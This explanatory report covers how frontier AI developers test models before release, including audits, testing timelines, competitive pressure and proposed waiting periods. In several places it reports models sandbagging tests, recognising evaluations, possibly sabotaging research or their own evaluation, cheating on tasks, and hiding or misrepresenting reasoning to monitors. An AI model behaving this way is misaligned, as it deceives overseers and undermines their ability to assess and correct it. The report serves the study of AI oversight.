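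Developers could improve their chance of finding missed failures, with about the same number of thorough tests, by auditing models that scored near the indicative threshold at a higher rate. Suppose 20 of the 83 passing models scored just below it. Auditing 30% of these and 4% of the other 63 takes about 8.5 thorough tests. If both missed failures are among the 20, the chance of finding at least one rises from 19% to 51%. To estimate the total number of missed failures, the developer can correct for the unequal rates by counting each failure found near the threshold as 3.3 failures and each one found elsewhere as 25.

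Models with low scores still need some audits, because a model that deliberately does badly on a capability test may score far below the threshold. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it among the abilities it is still learning to measure. Several developers could pool their audits if their quick and thorough tests were similar enough.

A developer can release a model after it passes the quick test and run the audit in the following weeks, so the audit doesn't delay the release. The audit still takes money and staff time, and if the model fails it, people will already have been using the model.

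### Whether developers publish such checks

No large developer appears to use random audits to measure and publish how often its quick tests miss failures. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes close to promising such audits when it describes "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations". But it does not say how often these will happen, how the company will choose the models, or whether it will report failures that the quick tests missed.

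In one partial check, OpenAI compared its models' behaviour in simulated conversations with their behaviour after release, and published the large errors as well as the successes. The comparison covered ordinary misbehaviour but not dangerous capabilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated red-teaming system that could match the combined findings of hundreds of bug bounty participants searching for jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with its recent bounties on the biological weapons classifiers. This comparison of a quick method with a slow one is useful, but it covers only one kind of safeguard, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

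Outside evaluators have also reviewed a decision not to raise an alarm. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a private version of its August report and much other internal information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

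If METR is right, this was a missed alarm that did not lead to serious danger, the kind of error that early warnings are supposed to allow for. We can't estimate how often such errors happen from one case that wasn't chosen at random, but it shows that a second look at a cleared model can lead to a different conclusion.

### Who decides when to look deeper

In most of these schemes, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it needs more testing. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, outsiders test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that the release "warrants deeper testing" and if such testing is "available and feasible". According to the commentary on the framework, the previous version promised independent audits, OpenAI ignored that promise, and the new wording is weaker but more honest.

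Vague thresholds give the company more room for judgement. The commentary points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't specify how many novices the model would have to help. A model that enables one novice in 10,000 to make a weapon and a model that enables all of them might both qualify. If the company hasn't settled this before testing, even a well-run human trial may not show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

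thezvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic's new policy, which contains public goals and what thezvi regards as only soft commitments. Anthropic's argument for flexibility goes back to its first year with such a policy. It found that fixed rules sometimes required it to meet the letter of an ambiguous requirement when a different test would have been more informative. Flexibility is easier to defend if someone outside the company can ask for more evidence. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

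OpenAI has started to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. They will examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Assessors with this access would be well placed to audit models that had passed the quick tests, if their agreements let them choose which models to audit.

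Discretion can also lead a company to do more than its rules require. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

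### Updates that inherit earlier results

Many releases are modified versions of a model that has already been tested. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) if it shows an unexpectedly large increase in capability. If the original model was below the High threshold, a distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

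For distilled and compressed models this is usually reasonable, because they tend to be weaker than the original. Fine-tuning is more of a problem because it can add abilities that the developer doesn't expect and may not discover without testing for them. OpenAI's 2026 document partly addresses this with "lighter-touch" evaluations, which the company may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The results help it decide whether to add safeguards or update its report on the model.

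OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception avoids work on a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the older model.

Small changes can add up. Suppose the last thoroughly tested model scored 40% on a quick test, a score of 60% would be dangerous, and each update adds 3 points. If the developer compares each update with the one before and runs thorough tests only after an increase of at least 10 points, no update will trigger them, even though the seventh will score 61%. Comparing each update with the last thoroughly tested model would trigger them at the fourth update, which scores 52%.

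Anthropic's old rule avoided this problem because it measured change from the last full assessment. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would have multiplied it by 4.1 in total, just enough to trigger a new assessment. The six-month limit covered improvements that the compute figure might miss. OpenAI's fixed indicative thresholds would also catch gradual change, but only if the company reruns the quick tests on the updates.

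A model can also become more capable without further training. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which appear to run the same model several times in parallel and select the best answer. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated the ordinary reasoning model's results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not repeat most of the safety tests. It made an exception for biology, because the ordinary model was close to the High threshold and the extra computation could raise its scores.

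That exception shows why inherited results can mislead. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions on a test correctly, and the indicative threshold is 60%. If the Pro version generated four independent answers to each question and selected a correct one whenever there was one, it would score 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%. The real gain would be smaller, because the answers are not independent and the selection is imperfect, but the score could still cross the threshold.

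Mahajan and a co-author criticised OpenAI in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card that covered only the ordinary version. They had noticed the problem when they accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro and got much higher scores than they expected. That model had been available since December, also without its own system card. They estimated that it was the strongest available model for some sensitive biology tasks for about two months.

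They later corrected the post to say that Pro was probably not a separate model and that OpenAI had followed the same practice since at least o3-pro. One reply argued that if the underlying model is safe even when an attacker builds tools around it, OpenAI's own version of those tools should be safe too. This is a good argument if the original tests used equally powerful tools. OpenAI's policy calls for testing with the most capable settings, but the authors found no public results that would let them check this for GPT-5.4 Pro. They thought it very unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

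New products may also need a new assessment. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card for "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. The model was the same, but an agent that is always running has more opportunities to act unsupervised than a chatbot that waits for a question. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a significant new feature means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy covers the change.

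Developers can also reuse safeguards from earlier models. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards and little safeguard testing beyond what it did for earlier models. Reusing a classifier that runs separately from the model saves a lot of work. Relying on earlier tests of a model's refusals is riskier, because further training can change how the model refuses.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newer models, partly because previous Claude models have not shown it. Its other evidence is how it trained the newer models and the results of testing them directly. The report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case earlier models would be a poor guide.

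Mahajan and the co-author suggest a practical way for outsiders to check inherited results. A team of one to three people would keep a standard set of safety tests ready and run it on every major model released without a substantive system card. The tests would all be quick and would come after release, but they would at least show which updates were much more capable than the version their developer tested.

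## How release schedules set the depth of testing

A safety policy can require a thorough test, but the release date often determines how long evaluators have to run it. Developers seldom publish how many days each test took, so most of the evidence comes from people who worked on the tests and from outside evaluators who recorded when they got access to a model.

### The 2025 report on OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but people evaluating the more capable o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure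 as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called this "reckless", quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times article appeared.

Sources said the reason was that OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They also criticised what the tests covered. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by fine-tuning a version of the model on a custom dataset to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on a biological task but none for newer models. OpenAI had also run some tests on checkpoints that it then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

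Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness with the help of automated tests. OpenAI added that no common standard required fine-tuning, that it documented its methods openly, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The comparison between six months and a few days is rough. GPT-4's testing may have taken longer because OpenAI was developing many of the tests for the first time, and it could reuse some of them for o3. But reuse doesn't explain the missing fine-tuning results, because each new model needs its own fine-tuning.

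### How long outside evaluators have had

Evaluators' own accounts give firmer dates. The table draws on METR's report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The last row repeats a case described earlier.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access before release | Main limitation |
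| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days, with a warning about a bug on the ninth | Could not verify OpenAI's statements about training |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | Three working days of tests on an early snapshot | Few scenarios, and rare sabotage could go unnoticed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than two weeks, with two checkpoints | No time for the experiments it thought necessary |
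| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AI Security Institute | None | No test before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Observations made 47 days before release | Covered only an early snapshot |

Only a small part of a two-week evaluation may be usable, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the later checkpoint was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR reran them and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after the warning.

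METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. It also tried OpenAI's own agent software, in case different tools would improve the score, but could not run it on exactly the same tasks. METR checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none, but described the sample as very limited. For other questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning, it relied on written answers from OpenAI.

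These gaps mattered less than they might have, because the model was far from the level METR considered dangerous, and a short test can be good enough when there is that much room for error. Even an aggressive forecast put OpenAI's models at a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, and METR thought a horizon below 20 hours would still pose little risk of the kinds it was studying.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the AI Security Institute used its three days to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside a company. It found no sabotage. But the model could tell which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time, so its awareness of being tested may have affected the result. The institute also warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident nobody would catch it.

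Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of the same model on 24 January and another on 26 January. It saw no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model in early February based on its other evidence. The system card presents Apollo's work as inconclusive, which is more useful to readers than reporting only that Apollo found nothing serious.

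The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested Opus 4.6 in biology and hacking. Governments now disagree about who should test first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, but the British institute had not. It was reportedly the first major model that the institute had not received before launch. Later that month the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tests, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In October a British minister said that the institute would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). If the two reviews must happen one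 after the other, either the release is delayed or the second institute gets less time.

### Tests on earlier versions of a model

Evaluators can start sooner if they test a model before its training ends. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions with fewer safeguards. Whether testing an early version is bad practice, as the former employee called it, depends on what the test measures.

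Testing early versions of a model can make a capability assessment more cautious. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, some with safety training and some without. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot in each area, so testing an extra snapshot could raise the estimate of the model's ability but never lower it.

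The rule doesn't work as well for behaviour and safeguards, which further training can change. One remedy is to run the slow test on the early version, then run the same quick tests on both versions to see whether they still behave alike. Publishing the results would also let outsiders judge OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The AI Security Institute later confirmed that its findings on the early snapshot of Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final model.

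### How often developers release new models

METR lists its past evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The list helps to date OpenAI's releases because METR published several of its reports on the day the model came out. The next table gives the gaps between some major releases, leaving out smaller ones in between.

| Developer | From | To | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
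| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 48 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 113 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | 104 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 69 days |

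The laboratory sessions in Active Site's biology trial took eight weeks. If the researchers had started such a trial on the day Fable 5.1 came out, they would have had 13 days to analyse the results before Fable 5.2 replaced that model.

Developers can have more time to test a model than the gap between releases, because they work on several models at once and can begin a test before training is complete. Smaller human trials do fit into the schedule. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a trial in which experts used the model for biology work. The model was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still made critical errors that would have ruined the procedures. The trial ended in time for this result to contribute to the release decision.

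### A simple model of when to stop testing

A short calculation with invented figures illustrates how commercial pressure can reduce testing even if a company weighs its risks carefully.

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose the number of days, T, to test it before release. Each day of delay costs c. There is a probability p that the model has a serious failure, and the chance that the failure is still undetected falls exponentially, at a rate λ (lambda) per day. An undetected failure costs L. The total expected cost is

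cT + L × p × exp(−λT).

The developer should continue until another day of testing costs as much as the expected loss it prevents, which is when c = λLp × exp(−λT). Solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(λLp/c).

Let λ be 0.05, so that each day of testing finds about 5% of the remaining failures. Let p be 20%, L be $1,000 million and c be $2 million. Then λLp/c is 5, and the best testing time is ln(5)/0.05, or about 32 days.

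Competition raises c, because customers may go to a rival while the company is still testing. The company may also bear only part of the loss, for example if most of the victims of a cyberattack never receive compensation. Either change can have a large effect:

| Situation | Best testing time for the company | Chance of an undetected failure at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 32 days | 4% |
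| Delay costs $8 million a day | 4.5 days | 16% |
| Company bears a quarter of the loss | 4.5 days | 16% |
| Both | 0 days | 20% |

The second and third cases give the same answer because multiplying the cost of delay by four has the same effect on the formula as dividing the loss by four. In the third case, counting everyone's losses, testing for 32 days costs $64 million in delay and leaves an expected loss of $40 million, a total of $104 million. Testing for 4.5 days costs $9 million in delay and leaves an expected loss of $160 million, a total of $169 million. The shorter test is still better for the company because other people pay $120 million of the $160 million loss.

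Part of the higher cost of delaying a release falls only on the company. If a customer moves to a rival's equally good model, the company loses money but the customer loses little. A company facing competition may therefore test for less time than would be best for society, even if it would pay for all the damage its model caused.

The exponential curve suits automated searches and red teaming, which can find a failure on any day, but not human trials. An eight-week trial produces no result on the fifth day, so the company has to run all of it or none. At $2 million a day, a 56-day delay costs $112 million, which is worthwhile if the trial reduces the chance of a $1 billion loss by more than 11.2 percentage points. At $8 million a day, the reduction would have to be more than 44.8 points, which is impossible if the chance started at 20%. Commercial pressure can shorten a red-teaming campaign,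 but it is more likely to remove a long trial from the release decision altogether.

### Earlier work on software and races

The formula comes from research on when to stop testing software. In the late 1970s Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto modelled the discovery of bugs with the same kind of curve, in which the number found each day falls as fewer remain. They then calculated when releasing a program would cost the least. If a program starts with *a* bugs, testers find the remaining bugs at a rate *b* per day, each bug costs *d* more to fix after release than before, and each day of testing costs *c*, the cheapest time to release is after (1/*b*) × ln(*abd*/*c*) days. This is the formula above with bugs in place of a single serious failure.

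Software companies can estimate these numbers better than AI developers can. A large program may have thousands of bugs, so its testers can watch the rate of discovery fall and fit a curve to it. An AI developer looking for one catastrophic failure has no such data. Software companies can also usually patch a bug after release, whereas some of the harms AI evaluators worry about cannot be undone.

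*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of competition among several teams trying to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much the team minds losing to that rival.

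Suppose the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.3. The second team prefers this to losing if s − 0.3 > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > 0.3/e. To stay in front, the leader must therefore keep its safety level to a maximum of 0.3/e. With an enmity (e) of 1, that maximum is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, it is 0.6 and the chance is 40%.

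In this model, more teams and greater hostility between teams can make a disaster more likely. Better information about the teams' abilities can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must give up to win.

These percentages do not transfer to today's developers, who release new models every few months without any one of them winning everything. But people inside the industry describe similar pressures. Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and a fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, September 2026). In the race model, that fear is a form of enmity. A company that sincerely thinks its rivals are reckless has more reason to hurry, even if its main concern is safety.

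Refusing to compete may also achieve little if a rival takes the business. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not how long anyone tested them, but OpenAI's deal shows how quickly a competitor can step in.

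Both companies' preparations to sell shares to the public added to the pressure in 2026. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI announced the same day that it would soon release Astra broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The timing suggests that the companies watch each other closely, though it doesn't prove that either rushed its tests.

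There is also evidence that companies do not simply race to release. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August when it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not slow down with it, and held that same week that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The formula for testing time allows for such a delay. If an early test raises the estimated chance of a serious failure from 20% to 50%, the best testing time at $8 million a day rises from 4.5 days to 23. An alarming result from a quick test can therefore justify waiting despite considerable competitive pressure, but the company has no reason to wait if the test misses the problem.

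### Arguments for shorter tests

Delaying a release has drawbacks for users as well as for the company. A new model may be more useful than the one it replaces, and it may correct known faults. Anthropic's September update, for instance, addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and unnecessary refusals. If a new model gives 10 harmful answers a day where the old one gives 30, each day of delay results in 20 additional harmful answers. A developer should weigh these against the failures that further testing might find.

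Companies also argue for wide access for its own sake. When the US government asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), "We believe in broad access". The company had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for and fixing weaknesses in the safeguards, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) objected less to rules than to unpredictable decisions about access. One of them, Mark Pincus, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

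Testing also finds less with each additional day. With the original figures in the illustration, the first ten days reduce the chance of an undetected failure by 7.9 points, from 20% to 12.1%. Ten more days after the first month reduce it by only 1.8 points, from 4.5% to 2.7%.

This applies to more of the same kind of testing, but a new kind of test can start finding failures quickly again. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried a pilot version of its automated audit in which the model operated a computer through its screen. In one case the model used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Such misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5, which had been public for about ten weeks by then, behaved similarly in the same pilot. More days of text-only testing would probably not have revealed this weakness.

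The strongest argument for shorter tests is that automation gets more done in a day. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 20 AI auditors at a time, collected their findings, had a model propose 20 new lines of investigation, and repeated this about 50 times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations. These helped show, among other things, that the model reliably refused ordinary requests for help making controlled drugs but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas.

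Suppose automation makes testing four times as effective per day, so that λ rises from 0.05 to 0.2. Even if delay costs $8 million a day, the best testing time is then 8 days, and the chance of an undetected failure at release is 4%, the same as after 32 days of the slower tests. A short testing period therefore does not prove that the testing was careless. To judge how thorough it was, outsiders would need to know how much faster the tests now find failures, and developers rarely publish data that would show this.

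Automation can also create new risks when time is short. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

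Short schedules can also leave too little time for elicitation. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard set. Evaluators can run the standard version of an automated test many times without discovering that a different version would have given a much higher score.

### When more time is not enough

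Some problems would remain even if evaluators had unlimited time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. More runs of the same tasks would have reduced the statistical error but would not have settled which estimate to use.

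METR was somewhat reassured because the model's misbehaviour was obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported it. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the legal right to block METR's conclusions if they were based on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

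By November, some staff at the leading companies doubted that any available test could justify releasing their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others thought companies should stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

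An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Responding to the suggestion that companies might reserve their strongest models for internal use, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

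The sources were anonymous, and the article does not establish how many employees share their view. But hidden misbehaviour would change how long it is best to test. Suppose half of the 20% risk in the original example comes from failures that the model hides too well for tests to find. The best testing time then falls from 32 days to 18, because extra days help only with the other half. The chance of an undetected failure at release rises from 4% to 14%, and no amount of testing can bring it below 10%.

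The formula assumes that the company will eventually release the model, so a company that follows it would test for 18 days and then release. An expected loss of $140 million would remain, so the company should also ask whether the benefits of the release are worth that much. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced its pause in the general release of new advanced models.

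## Minimum testing periods, limited releases and testing after release

Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026, which gave its evaluators more time. A law could require every company to give evaluators a minimum testing period. Evaluators could also start earlier, by working inside the company while a model is still in training, or test for longer while only a limited group of users has the model.

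### Evaluators' time under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may also show compliance in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

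The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of how long evaluators need to design, debug, run and analyse their tests for most serious risks, not as a compulsory wait before release. The right amount of time depends on the risk and on how new the method is, and a developer can start the tests before training ends. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must report to the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and how it assessed them, according to the unofficial reader's edition, *Code of Practice* (2025).

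Outside evaluators have rarely had twenty business days, or four weeks, to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* finds that METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and worked on it for about three weeks. That was apparently the longest documented period for any recent model. A few months later, METR had about 11 business days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the AI Security Institute had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6. The companies may still have complied with the Code by relying on other evaluations.

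The Code also says that evaluators should get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. Their elicitation should at least match what likely attackers could manage. The results must also have "external validity", meaning they can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Little evidence links safety tests to outcomes, so this requirement may be harder to meet than the 20 days.

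Developers who follow the Code must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they searched early and found nobody suitable, or their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and it uses similar safeguards on the other two, it has little left to do for them.

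The developer can use this exception only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

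This is tiered evaluation, in which a quick test helps decide whether to run a thorough one. The rule deals well with small changes that add up, because a reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out. A developer therefore can't build a long chain of lightly tested models by comparing each with the one before.

The comparison of scores is less reliable. If a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, and which of them scores higher on each of ten benchmarks is purely by chance, the probability that the new model scores no higher on any of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Developers will therefore often need to rely on the allowance for negligible differences, and a generous allowance would let a slightly more dangerous model pass. Conversely, saturated benchmarks can hide a real difference in capability.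 Developers are supposed to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and allow a wide safety margin, but the Code does not specify how wide.

If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessment it skipped. At its recent pace, Anthropic would have released two newer models by then.

### Proposals for a compulsory wait

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Its sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend this period substantially. The wait is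 meant to keep AI from accelerating its own development beyond human control. A separate principle covers testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

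*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published earlier the same month, proposes a stricter rule. A developer could use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing the checkpoint's "hash" with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one whose hash the developer filed, without having kept a copy of the model.

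The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find. Some appear only when many copies work together or when one copy works for a long time. A family of models would fall under the rule once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Weak models would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could stop it.

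Developers could continue training a checkpoint while it waited. annawang considered blocking that too, but concluded that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

| Rule | Length | What has to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | 20 business days, as an example | Nothing, since the period is for the evaluators' work |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Use of the model to improve future frontier models |
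| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | The same |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All use inside the company except safety testing |

### How much a wait would slow AI progress

Gould and Bostock (2026) give the most specific estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They added the waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's newest "takeoff model", a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. In this simulation, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

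If a company finishes a new model every 70 days and has no waiting period, the newest model available for research is between 0 and 70 days old, or 35 days on average. A 14-day wait raises the average to 49 days, and a 60-day wait raises it to 95. Research continues during the wait, but with a slightly older model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones:

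| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The two sets of figures are consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland's figures are also the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably cause less delay.

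In September, Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would gain less time than that. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a rival proposal, to cap the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Independent auditors would verify how companies use their computers. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research.

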